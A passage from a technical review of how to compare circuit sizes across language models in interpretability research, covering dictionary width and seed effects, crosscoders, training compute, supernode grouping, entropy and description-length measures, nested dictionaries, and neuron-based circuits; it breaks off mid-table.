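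An invented example shows why the last step matters. Suppose a small model's graph has 60 nodes at a replacement score of 0.60, and a large model's has 50 nodes at 0.40. The large model's circuit is smaller by node count alone, but pruning the small model's graph to a score of 0.40 leaves only 25 nodes. At equal scores, the large model's circuit is therefore twice the size of the small model's.

The table adds more invented results, from other dictionaries. The first number in each cell is for the original dictionary, and the range covers all the dictionaries for that model.

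| Replacement score after pruning | Nodes, small model | Nodes, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8 (7–11) | 18 (14–23) |
| 0.40 | 25 (20–33) | 50 (41–64) |
| 0.60 | 60 (48–81) | not reached |

At scores of 0.20 and 0.40, every dictionary for the large model gives more nodes than any dictionary for the small one. No choice among these dictionaries could reverse the ranking, which is much better evidence than a single ratio of 2. If the ranges overlapped, the ranking would depend on the dictionary. The models can't be compared at 0.60 because the large model's curve doesn't reach that score, and extending it would be guesswork. Real curves might cross, with the larger model needing more nodes for a rough explanation but fewer for a detailed one.

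Researchers also have to decide how to combine results from different dictionaries. They can take the lowest node count from any dictionary at each score, but this is fair only if both models have the same number of dictionaries, since a larger selection is more likely to include an unusually compact graph. The L0 used in training should also not be too low. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, graphs from the denser Gemma Scope 2 transcoders were still among the best after pruning to few features per token.

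Because the replacement score depends on path length, a second set of curves should use faithfulness, which researchers measure by ablation. Here too, circuit size means little without the score, because a circuit that preserves little of a model's performance can be small in a model of any size. Shi and colleagues note that the sparse feature circuits Marks and colleagues actually interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21. The faithfulness test should exclude error nodes, since a few of them could account for most of the performance.

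### Variation between training runs

Two dictionaries trained with identical settings still differ if they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights. They matched each feature with one counterpart in the other dictionary and counted it as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the counterpart's.

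Two dictionaries of 32,768 features, trained with different seeds on an MLP in Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in no other run. Dictionaries of 131,072 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features.

These figures are far below the 94% that Leask and colleagues found in GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier studies used narrower dictionaries with ReLU instead of TopK. In their tests, overlap fell as width or the number of active features grew, and rose with longer training. It was also much lower for Llama than for smaller models at the same expansion factor, although the Llama dictionary had more features. Seed variation may therefore be greater in the larger model, so a comparison needs repeated runs for both models.

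The settings researchers change to match two models also affect how reproducible the features are. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable across seeds when 64 were active at a time, 56% when 128 were, and almost none when 256 were. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found about 9,800 features shared across runs in TopK transcoders with 32,000 features and 22,000 in those with a million, little more than twice as many in a dictionary about 32 times as wide. A researcher who widens the large model's dictionary to match its error may therefore add mostly features that another run would not find.

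This problem does not show up in reconstruction error. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained eight pairs of TopK autoencoders on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, six of them from different seeds. In the earlier layer, unexplained variance ranged only from 10.90% to 10.94%. But much of an attribution graph disappeared when Li transferred it from one run's features to another's and each run kept only its own active features. The missing part was on features that fell just short of the top *k*.

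Whether a feature becomes a node can therefore depend on a very small difference in its input. In public TopK dictionaries for Pythia models, reducing one feature's activation by 10% changed the set of active features in the next layer in about a fifth to a quarter of cases.

Node counts may be more reproducible than the nodes themselves. TopK fixes the unpruned count, whichever features the dictionary learned. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface forms. If the same holds in circuits, the number of strong nodes that survive a strict pruning threshold should vary less between seeds than the number of weak nodes that a lenient threshold lets through. The studies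 above compare features rather than node counts, so they do not test this.

A researcher can measure how much node count varies by chance by repeating at least one configuration per model with several seeds. A difference between models should clearly exceed that variation. The original Gemma Scope cannot be used for this because its developers initialised every autoencoder with the same seed, as they told Paulo and Belrose.

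### Dictionaries trained on both models

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on activations from several places at once. When the places are in two different models, the models share one set of feature activations but have separate encoder and decoder weights:

$$\mathbf{a} = f(W_{enc}^{A}\mathbf{x}^{A} + W_{enc}^{B}\mathbf{x}^{B} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{A} = W_{dec}^{A}\mathbf{a}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{B} = W_{dec}^{B}\mathbf{a}.$$

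This works even if the residual streams have different widths, and it gives both models the same nominal dictionary width and L0. Because the same features are active in both models on every token, the unpruned node counts are also equal. The counts can differ only after pruning, or after researchers remove features that write almost nothing to one of the models.

The known artefacts arise when researchers decide which features belong to which model. Early crosscoders used an L1 penalty that multiplies each activation by the summed lengths of the feature's two decoder vectors. In 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and described two errors that result from this penalty.

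One error is that the penalty can remove a weak concept from one model's reconstruction. If a feature reconstructs a concept of strength *c* with strength *s*, minimising (*c* − *s*)² + λ*s* gives *s* = *c* − λ/2, or zero if *c* is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept with strength 3 in the large model and 0.4 in the small one is reconstructed at 2.5 and 0. The feature then appears to exist only in the large model.

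The other error is that a shared concept can become two features, one for each model. The L1 penalty is the same for the pair as for a single shared feature, so it gives no incentive to combine them. A TopK rule reduces this problem by favoring shared features, because one shared feature can reduce the error in both models while taking up one of the *k* places instead of two.

If a small model has 28 layers and a large one has 40, researchers must also decide which layers to pair. A crosscoder's joint encoder takes in activations from both models, so a feature in the small model's graph can be active because of something only the large model has computed. The small model's graph cannot explain that part of the feature's input. Crosscoders are therefore better suited to finding concepts that two models share than to counting the steps in their circuits.

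### What the experiment would cost

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of training cross-layer transcoders for two Gemma 2 models, assuming that H100 processors run at 50% of their maximum speed.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Floating-point operations | 3.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 6.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
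| H100 hours | about 210 | about 3,844 |

The 9B dictionary takes 18 times as much compute, mostly because it has 2.5 times as many features and uses three times as many training tokens. The remaining factor of about 2.4 comes from the model itself, because each feature has longer vectors and writes to more layers. A dictionary of 2 million features trained on a billion tokens would take about 510 hours for the 9B model, compared with 210 hours for the 2B model. In 210 hours, a researcher could train only about 820,000 features for the 9B model.

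These figures give a rough estimate of the training time for the full design. Suppose a researcher trains dictionaries of 0.5, 1 and 2 million features on a billion tokens, at two values of L0 and with two seeds each. The 12 dictionaries would take about 1,470 hours for the 2B model and 3,590 for the 9B model. The total of about 5,060 hours is only a third more than the single 9B dictionary in the table takes. Giving both models the same width per layer, instead of the same total width, would raise the training time to about 7,270 hours.

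Actual processor time could be much higher. *CLT-Forge* reports training a dictionary of about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 processor hours. Scaling down the Gemma 2 2B estimate gives about 19 processor hours for the same run. If the same sevenfold gap applied to the 24 Gemma dictionaries, they would take about 36,000 processor hours. Some of the work does not grow with the number of dictionaries, because researchers can store a model's activations once and reuse them for every dictionary. For the Llama run, compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4.

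Per-layer transcoders take less compute to train because each feature has only one decoder vector. If compute is proportional to the number of parameters, the 24 dictionaries would take about 540 hours by Anthropic's estimate, roughly a tenth as much as the cross-layer version. For Gemma 3, researchers could use the 20 existing sets of per-layer transcoders instead of training new ones. They would still have to train cross-layer transcoders for models above one billion parameters, because the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists those only for the 270M and 1B models.

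## Counting groups or information instead of features

Matching dictionaries takes a lot of compute, and it would be unnecessary if circuit size could be measured in a way that does not depend on the dictionary. Any candidate measure should at least stay the same when a dictionary splits a feature but the model does not change.

The raw node count fails this test because the same piece of a model can add more than one node to a graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski found three features in a Gemma Scope dictionary that match a single neuron of the original model. Two follow the neuron's positive values and one follows its negative values, so the neuron can add two nodes when it is strongly positive. Such splits are rare in these dictionaries.

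### Grouping features into supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues group nodes with similar roles into supernodes. In their acronym graph, the supernode that promotes a "D" in the right position contains six features, while the one that promotes an "A" contains one. Counting supernodes instead of features gives each role the same weight.

To connect the groups, they combine the edges between their members. For a source group *S* and a target group *T*, the edge is

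$$A_{S\to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} e_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} e_t}.$$

Here *A′<sub>ts</sub>* is the normalised weight of the edge from *s* to *t*, and *e<sub>t</sub>* is the fraction of *t*'s input that comes from outside its own group. The formula sums the contributions of the sources and takes a weighted average over the targets. If a source that supplies 0.6 of a target's input splits into two features that supply 0.3 each, the sum is still 0.6. If a target splits into two features with the same inputs, the average is unchanged. The edge therefore passes the test, as long as both halves of the split feature end up in the same group.

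The weights *e<sub>t</sub>* also keep repeated amplification from diluting an edge. Suppose a group contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The first takes 80% of its input from the token "Copenhagen" and 20% from an error node, and each of the others takes all its input from the one before. A simple average would set the edge from the token to the group at 0.11, because six of the seven features receive nothing directly from the token. The formula gives 0.8 because those six features have a weight of zero.

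The number of groups, however, depends on who does the grouping. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts and sometimes features with similar effects or connections, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. In a graph about Michael Jordan, one supernode combines features for "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities, along with a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Another researcher could reasonably split these features into three groups. The team calls the process somewhat subjective and leaves readers to judge whether the groups make sense. As with pruning thresholds, adjusting the groups until each diagram is readable could hide a difference between models.

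Grouping features does not correct for error nodes. A supernode cannot include features that the dictionary missed, so two models can have the same number of groups even if one graph leaves much more of its model's computation unexplained.

### Automated grouping

An automated procedure would at least treat both models the same way. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, a revision of the 2025 paper on probe prompting, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features by how they respond to a few related prompts. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model writes four or five variations, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". Fixed rules then give each feature a role and a name based on where it is most active. A feature that consistently peaks on "Texas" represents Texas, while one that peaks just before "Austin" promotes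 "Austin" as the next word. Features with the same role and name form a group.

On the Dallas prompt, the rules grouped far more features than a human annotator did:

| Grouping of the Dallas graph | Features grouped | Groups | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 21 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Probe prompting | 458 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Probe prompting grouped 22 times as many features but made only 1.6 times as many groups. The scores treat ungrouped features like error nodes, so they also show how much of the graph each set of groups covers.

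To test whether the groups affect the model's output, Birardi and Paulo weakened the groups for one state and amplified those for another. The model's answer changed to the second state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they changed random features, with the same number in each layer, and 4.2% when they chose features by influence alone. In the other domains, swapping groups worked in 77.8% of pairs for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters. These tests support the groups' labels more than the number of groups, since the same swap might work with the eight groups merged into four.

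Some of the rules would also need adjusting for a larger model. One rule counts a feature as promoting a word only from layer 7 onwards, a cut-off chosen for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Birardi and Paulo did not measure how sensitive their results are to such thresholds. The rules also exclude features that behave inconsistently across the variations. This could remove more features from a wide dictionary, because its features fire less reliably.

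Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method. They gave GPT-5 mini a short description of each feature and asked it to form groups from the 50 most influential features. It then assigned the remaining features in batches and merged or removed groups. The table gives averages over 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B.

| Features considered | Features grouped | Groups |
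|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | 33.7 | 6.6 |
| Top 50 | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Top 100 | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Top 200 | 88.5 | 8.1 |
| All | 207.5 | 8.3 |
| All, without the final merging step | 250.1 | 11.1 |

Between the top 50 and the full graph, the number of grouped features rises by a factor of 7.7, while the number of groups rises by only 17%. The groups also seem meaningful, since the method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions that require one, such as recalling Texas to get from Dallas to Austin.

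But part of this stability comes from instructing GPT-5 mini to create new groups only rarely after the first 50 features, so a larger model with many additional weak steps might get about the same number of groups. The method also ignores layers and connections, so several "Texas" features that act one after another form one group, whether they merely amplify a signal or perform separate steps. On arithmetic prompts, Patel and colleagues found the groups too coarse to show the known structure of the computation.

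They used a single set of transcoders, so their results do not show whether the number of groups stays the same when dictionary width changes. Grouping 100 prompts for each of the 20 sets of transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 would test this for around $1,200, at about 60 cents per graph.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups nodes by what they do in the graph instead of by description. Each node has an input profile, which records how much each input token contributes to the node, and an output profile, which records how much the node contributes to each candidate output. Two nodes are similar if both profiles match. The halves of an evenly split feature would have proportional profiles and therefore a similarity of 1, so the method is well suited to finding them.

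The number of groups cannot measure circuit size because the researchers choose it. They used 64 groups for questions about state capitals and 20 for a prompt that elicits harmful medical advice. On the capitals data, a standard measure of how clearly groups are separated was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, out of a maximum of 1. Neither value suggests a natural number of groups. The graphs consist of neurons and have no error nodes, so the researchers did not have to decide how to group around missing features.

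Groups that recur across prompts would be less arbitrary. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compresses many related circuits into supernodes, then looks for features that repeatedly appear in the same supernode. In circuits for continuing number sequences, this produced one group that detects an opening bracket and another that detects repeated context.

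### The effective number of nodes

Another option is to keep every feature but give weak ones less weight. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is a node's share of the total influence, the effective number of nodes is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The effective number of nodes equals the ordinary count when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when a single node dominates. Two nodes with shares of 0.5 each give an effective number of 2. If one of them splits into two nodes with shares of 0.25 each, the effective number rises to 2.83 and the ordinary count rises to 3. Grouping those two nodes returns the effective number to 2.

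Splitting a node with share *p* of the influence into equal halves multiplies the effective number by 2<sup>*p*</sup>, so splitting a node with 1% of the influence raises it by only 0.7%. But if every node splits into equal halves, the effective number doubles, just like the ordinary count. The inverse of the sum of squared shares, which gives even more weight to strong nodes, also doubles.

| Measure | Two equal nodes | One node split | Both nodes split |
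|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Exponential of entropy | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
| Inverse of summed squares | 2 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Exponential of entropy after grouping | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Entropy is more useful for reducing the effect of arbitrary pruning thresholds. Suppose 20 strong nodes share 80% of the influence equally and 200 weak nodes equally share the rest. Doubling the number of weak nodes without changing their combined influence raises the ordinary count from 220 to 420 but the effective number only from 52 to 60.

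Repeated amplification remains a problem. In the small graph used to explain pruning, features F1 and F2 have influences of 0.5 and 0.3, which gives an effective number of 1.94. Replacing F2 with a chain of three features, each with an influence of 0.3, raises it to 3.89. Grouping the chain brings the effective number back to 1.94 only if each path counts once toward the group's influence. Adding up the members' influences would give the group 0.9 instead of 0.3.

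A researcher could also correct for splitting without drawing boundaries between groups, by using similarities like those in *ADAG*. If *Z<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity of nodes *i* and *j*, between 0 and 1, the corrected number is

$$N_Z = \exp\!\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln \sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j\right).$$

This measure equals exactly 2 for shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 if the two features with 0.25 shares have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. The researcher doesn't have to choose a number of groups, but the result depends on how they measure similarity.

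None of these formulas recovers the features hidden in an error node. If four equally important features contribute to an output and the dictionary finds only two, a single error node may stand for the other two. The effective number should then be 4, but leaving out the error node gives 2, and including it as one node gives 2.83.

### An entropy measure tested at several widths

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, apply the same entropy formula to whole layers instead of circuits. A feature's share is its total activation over many inputs divided by the total for all features. They interpret the result as the number of neurons the layer would need to represent its features without interference. They then divide this number by the layer's actual number of neurons to measure superposition.

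They tested whether this number depends on dictionary width, using small networks with 64 hidden neurons. Each input contained 12 bits in three blocks of four, plus a signal that selected one block. The network had to decide whether the selected block contained an odd number of ones. This task limits how many meaningful features there can be. They trained sparse autoencoders with 32 to 1,024 features at several strengths of the L1 penalty.

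With a penalty coefficient of at least 0.1, the effective number levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a coefficient of 0.01, it kept rising at every width tested, which the team attributes to feature splitting. A coefficient of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

The plateau is encouraging, but a stable count is not necessarily correct, since a dictionary with almost no active features also gives a stable count. The task has only 12,288 possible inputs, while language contains far more distinctions for a wider dictionary to learn. In theory, a sparsity penalty can also encourage splitting, so a penalty that produces a plateau here may not produce one in a language model.

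Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that absolute counts vary with the dictionary but maintain that comparisons under identical configurations remain valid. Their main comparisons give this claim limited support. They measured how adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately misleading inputs, changes the effective number of features. Every dictionary had four times as many features as the layer had neurons, so a layer with 8 neurons got 32 features and one with 512 got 2,048. But they divided each result by the value for the same architecture without adversarial training, so both counts in the ratio came from dictionaries of equal width. A comparison between Gemma 3 1B and 27B has no such baseline, and "identical configurations" could mean equal width or an equal expansion factor.

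The absolute numbers are also uncertain. In one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 features were active. The paper gives the layer's effective number as 5,600 in one place and about 10,000 in another.

The measure has no term for replacement error. Bereska and colleagues note that poor reconstruction can lower the count and feature splitting can raise it. They suggest treating features that always occur together as probable splits. This would detect overlapping copies but would miss cases where a feature splits into several that are never active together.

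### Description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues measure the size of an explanation by the number of bits needed to transmit it. A sender would have to state which features are active and how strongly, and also send the dictionary once so that the receiver can rebuild the activations. For a dictionary of *n* features, with *B* bits for each activation strength, the cost per token is at most about

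$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 n).$$

For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but its formula gives about 2,006. Either way, both extremes take more bits than the ordinary dictionary. The comparison somewhat favours the ordinary dictionary, since it reproduces only 93% of the variance, while the extremes lose nothing.

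Doubling the width adds one bit for every active feature. In the GPT-2 example, a dictionary twice as wide is worthwhile only if L0 falls by more than 4.4% at the same error.

The same reasoning can decide whether a particular split pays. In the toy case with properties A and B, a dictionary can have one feature for each or separate features for "A only", "B only" and "both". A more exact calculation uses the entropy of each feature being on or off. With A and B each present on 20% of tokens, the costs are:

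| A and B occur together on | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of tokens (independent) | 1.44 bits | 1.51 bits |
| 10% of tokens | 1.44 bits | 1.41 bits |

The three-feature dictionary has the lower L0 in both rows, so a sparsity penalty always favours it. Description length favours it only when A and B occur together often enough.

The additional feature also lengthens the dictionary by one direction, which in GPT-2 has 768 numbers and takes 6,144 bits at 8 bits per number. The saving in the second row is 0.037 bits per token, so it would offset these extra bits after about 167,000 tokens. Dictionaries are trained on hundreds of millions of tokens or more, so including the dictionary's length in the total does little to prevent splitting.

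The description length of one dictionary fails the splitting test because a redundant feature adds bits, but the minimum over all dictionaries passes because adding a longer description doesn't change the shortest one. Finding that minimum requires training many dictionaries, so the measure doesn't avoid the work of matching them.

Ayonrinde and colleagues set a tolerance for error and compare only dictionaries whose loss stays below it. Error within the tolerance adds nothing to the bit count. A researcher comparing two models must therefore choose an equivalent tolerance for each, which is the same problem as matching on error.

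Without that step, description length mostly reproduces differences in L0. For the equally wide Qwen-3 transcoders, at 7 bits per activation, the formula gives about 460 bits per token for the 1.7B model, which has an L0 of 19, and about 1,360 for the 14B model, which has an L0 of 56. Their ratio equals the ratio of the L0 values. The calculation also covers only the activations in one layer and leaves out the connections in a circuit.

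### Nested dictionaries and meta-SAEs

Description length also favours hierarchies. If 20% of inputs concern animals and 10% concern birds, separate features for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.94 bits per input. Stating whether there is an animal and, if so, whether it is a bird takes 0.92 bits. An ordinary sparsity penalty discourages this hierarchy, as it does with "dog" and "labrador".

Ameisen and colleagues similarly argue that dictionaries should allow features at several levels of abstraction to coexist. One of the two possible approaches they mention is the meta-SAE, a second dictionary trained on the features of the first. In the toy case, a perfect meta-SAE would break the feature for "both" into A and B. Counting distinct parts would then give two whether the original dictionary had two features or three, so this count would pass the splitting test.

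The meta-SAE that Leask and colleagues trained for GPT-2 was far from perfect, so a circuit described in its parts would have error both from activity that the original dictionary missed and from the portion of each feature that the parts don't explain. A meta-SAE also has its own width, which researchers would have to match between models.

The other approach is to train a nested, or Matryoshka, dictionary. Its features have a fixed order, and training requires the first *m*<sub>1</sub> features to reconstruct the target on their own, then the first *m*<sub>2</sub>, and so on up to the full width:

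$$L = \sum_j \|\mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}_{m_j}\|^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}.$$

Here **ŷ**<sub>*m*<sub>j</sub></sub> is the reconstruction from the first *m*<sub>j</sub> features. If the first level has room for "dog" but not for individual breeds, the "dog" feature has to cover labradors too, because leaving labradors to a more specific feature at a later level would make the first reconstruction worse.

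*How does My Model Fail?* (2025) applies this kind of training to transcoders. Its Matryoshka transcoder predicts one layer of a classifier from another, to find features related to a scene's physical plausibility. The objective can therefore be combined with transcoders, but the paper does not test whether it makes node counts in language model circuits more stable.

In principle, a researcher could build graphs for a small and a large model from the first 1,000 features per layer, then from the first 4,000 and the first 16,000. Adding levels to widen the dictionary should change the early features much less than retraining an ordinary dictionary would. Features could still split within a level, and the first 1,000 might be broad categories in one model but fairly specific concepts in the other. Researchers would therefore still need to report replacement scores with the node counts at each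 level.

Reading a graph at a coarse level also makes its error nodes larger, because they then include whatever the later features would explain. Researchers know the later features' contributions, so they can separate these from the rest of the error. They could then report how much of the error disappears at a finer level and how much remains with the full dictionary.

Nested training could also reduce the compute needed to compare curves, because one training run provides several widths. The 24 cross-layer transcoders in the previous section's design for Gemma 2 would take about 5,060 processor hours. Eight nested dictionaries of 2 million features would take about 2,900 processor hours if the additional loss terms require little extra compute.

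## Using neurons or sparse weights as the unit

Supernodes, entropy measures and nested dictionaries all start from separately trained features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) build circuits from the model's own MLP neurons instead. The architecture fixes the list of neurons, so there is no dictionary width, sparsity penalty or random seed to choose.

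Researchers had largely avoided neurons because neurons are polysemantic and circuits made from them seemed too large. Arora and colleagues attribute the circuits' size to two choices in earlier work: which numbers to count as neurons and how to rank them.

### Activations instead of outputs

Each MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B takes in a vector of 4,096 numbers, computes 14,336 neuron activations from it, and combines these into an output vector of 4,096 numbers. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders used the 4,096 output coordinates as the neuron baseline, whereas Arora and colleagues use the 14,336 activations.

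The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each activation separately, so rotating the axes of the activation space would change what the layer computes. Single axes can therefore be meaningful, but the MLP's output has no preferred axes, so one meaningful direction there may be spread over many coordinates.

To rank neurons, the team uses relevance patching (RelP), which needs one backward pass. It compares a prompt *x* with an altered prompt *x′* and gives neuron *v* the score

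$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

Here *m* is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The gradient comes from a simplified model with the same output on the prompt. Like a local replacement model, it holds attention patterns and normalisation denominators constant. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two linear functions of the input, *g* and *u*, and a factor *s* that depends on *g*. RelP also treats *s* as a constant.

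RelP also halves the gradient at the product, because multiplying each input by its gradient would otherwise count the activation twice. If *s* = 1, *g* = 3 and *u* = 2, the activation is 6, but this method gives 6 for *g* and another 6 for *u*. Without the halving, the attribution for a path through ten MLP layers would be 1,024 times too large.

### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

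Arora and colleagues tested the method on a subject-verb agreement benchmark from Marks and colleagues. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of the benchmark's four sentence templates, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. They counted a neuron once for each token position where it appears.

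They measured faithfulness by setting all neurons outside the circuit to their average activations. A perfect circuit scores 1, meaning it preserves the whole preference for the correct verb. They also ablated the circuit itself, which should remove the preference entirely. They call this second measure completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness score of an attribution graph.

Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. That result used integrated gradients, an older method that averages gradients over several points between the two prompts. With this method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features did. With RelP, this difference disappeared, and circuits of about 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both measures.

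Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so 200 is about 0.04% of them. However, the test ablates only neurons and leaves attention heads working, so the figure excludes whatever attention contributes. Even a small set of neurons can have many connections. In a separate test that started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and selected 23 by hand for the diagram. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

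The team repeated the agreement test on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In both models, activations gave much smaller circuits than outputs and came close to autoencoder features. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't state a circuit size for either model or discuss whether the larger one needs more neurons.

The Gemma 2 2B test also included autoencoders of two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer. Arora and colleagues report that width did not significantly affect circuit size. Few studies have measured this effect directly, and the result suggests that feature splitting does not always enlarge circuits. But the test covers only one grammatical task and one fourfold increase in width.

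### A tenfold gap that follows from the cut-off

Li and Subramani also compared neurons with autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B and found that feature circuits were far smaller. At their main setting, the average task circuit had 226 units when built from features and 2,242 when built from neurons. The ratio of neurons to features ranged from 8 when they kept the top 1% of units on each prompt to 19 when they kept the top 30%.

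The percentage cut-off can account for this gap. For features, it applies only to those whose activation differs between the prompt and its altered version, so the top 10% is roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features per prompt. For neurons, it applies to all 239,616 in the model, so the top 10% is 23,962. The cut-off alone therefore produces a ratio of neurons to features between 8 and 22, regardless of what the units do, and the measured ratios of 8 to 19 fall within that range.

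The same rule would distort a comparison between models. Taking the top 10% of neurons selects about 18,000 in Gemma 3 1B and 133,000 in Gemma 3 27B, even if both models use the same number of neurons for the task.

The effects of ablation are more informative than the sizes. Removing the 226 features reduced accuracy about as much as removing the 2,242 neurons, each relative to removing random units of the same kind, so features may be the more compact description. But the strongest 226 neurons might account for most of the accuracy loss, and a single pair of sizes cannot rule this out. The units also come from different parts of the model, since these features describe the residual stream, which combines the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers, while each neuron contributes to a single MLP layer.

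Li and Subramani checked whether features would recur less often across prompts in a wider dictionary, as they might if features split. They used autoencoders with about 65,000 features per layer on the three tasks where features had recurred most. The share of a typical prompt's circuit that belonged to the task circuit stayed the same for two tasks and fell slightly for addition. Features still recurred more than neurons did. For addition, the share had been 41% for features in the narrower dictionary, compared with 4% for neurons. The control suggests that the recurrence result does not depend much on width, but it did not test whether circuit size does.

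### When features are neurons

Neuron circuits and feature circuits can look alike because many features nearly copy a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted these neuron features in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of feature nodes for every transcoder tested except one, which had about 38%. In the first third, the share never exceeded 33%.

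Replacing features with neurons should therefore matter less for tasks that depend on later layers, and subject-verb agreement may be one of them. In the template with "near the cars", Arora and colleagues found that the neurons for the noun's number were generally in the middle layers and those for the verb's form in very late ones.

Dictionaries have a clearer advantage for narrow concepts in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for units that detect common word pairs, such as "social security". They took the best unit for each of 1,500 pairs and checked the text that activated it most strongly. That text contained the pair 75.6% of the time for transcoder features from Gemma Scope 2, but almost never for neurons.

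They also compared replacement scores on 30 prompts at equal L0, keeping only the strongest neurons on each token. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. So whether neurons give a less complete graph than features depends on which transcoder is used.

The ranking also depends on the measure. With a trained linear correction to each layer's output, the strongest neurons reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did but left more of the variance unexplained.

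| | Arora and colleagues | Li and Subramani | Shabalin and Piotrowski |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | subject-verb agreement | six tasks, including addition and science questions | predicting the next word of short texts |
| Features | sparse autoencoders at several places | sparse autoencoders on the residual stream | transcoders |
| Basis of comparison | circuit size at equal faithfulness | fixed percentage of units | replacement score at equal L0 |
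| Dictionary error | can join the circuit as a node | stays in place during ablation | lowers the score |
| Result | about equal sizes | feature circuits about ten times smaller | depends on the transcoder |

Different treatments of error shift the results in different directions. Letting error terms join the circuit makes feature circuits look smaller, yet neurons did about as well in the agreement test. Li and Subramani instead leave the error untouched when they ablate features. The error contains 53% of the variance in layer 22, so some of the information they try to remove may survive and make the features seem less important.

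The attribution method also affects which neurons end up in a circuit. Li and Subramani got their size ratios with a form of integrated gradients, the kind of method that had put neurons at a disadvantage in the agreement test. When they built neuron circuits for the same task with both integrated gradients and RelP, the two circuits shared on average only 16% of their combined neurons. Two groups that start from the same neurons can therefore publish very different circuits if they use different attribution methods.

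### What neurons fix

Using neurons as the unit avoids the need to train dictionaries, which limits many comparisons. Li and Subramani could study neurons in all five of their main models, but they studied features in only one because the other four would have required 108 new autoencoders.

There is no reconstruction error if the graph includes every neuron. But neurons are rarely exactly zero, so a ten-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B has about 4.6 million neuron activations. Researchers have to discard most of them, which introduces a new error. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that keeping only the strongest neurons gave a squared error larger than the variance of the MLP output until they added the trained correction. This error is still easier to investigate than dictionary error, because researchers know which neurons they discarded and can restore them.

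### A width set by the architecture

A model's neurons have a width and an expansion factor, as a dictionary does, but the model's designers chose both. The table uses the layer sizes that Shabalin and Piotrowski list for Gemma 3.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Neurons per residual dimension | Layers | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
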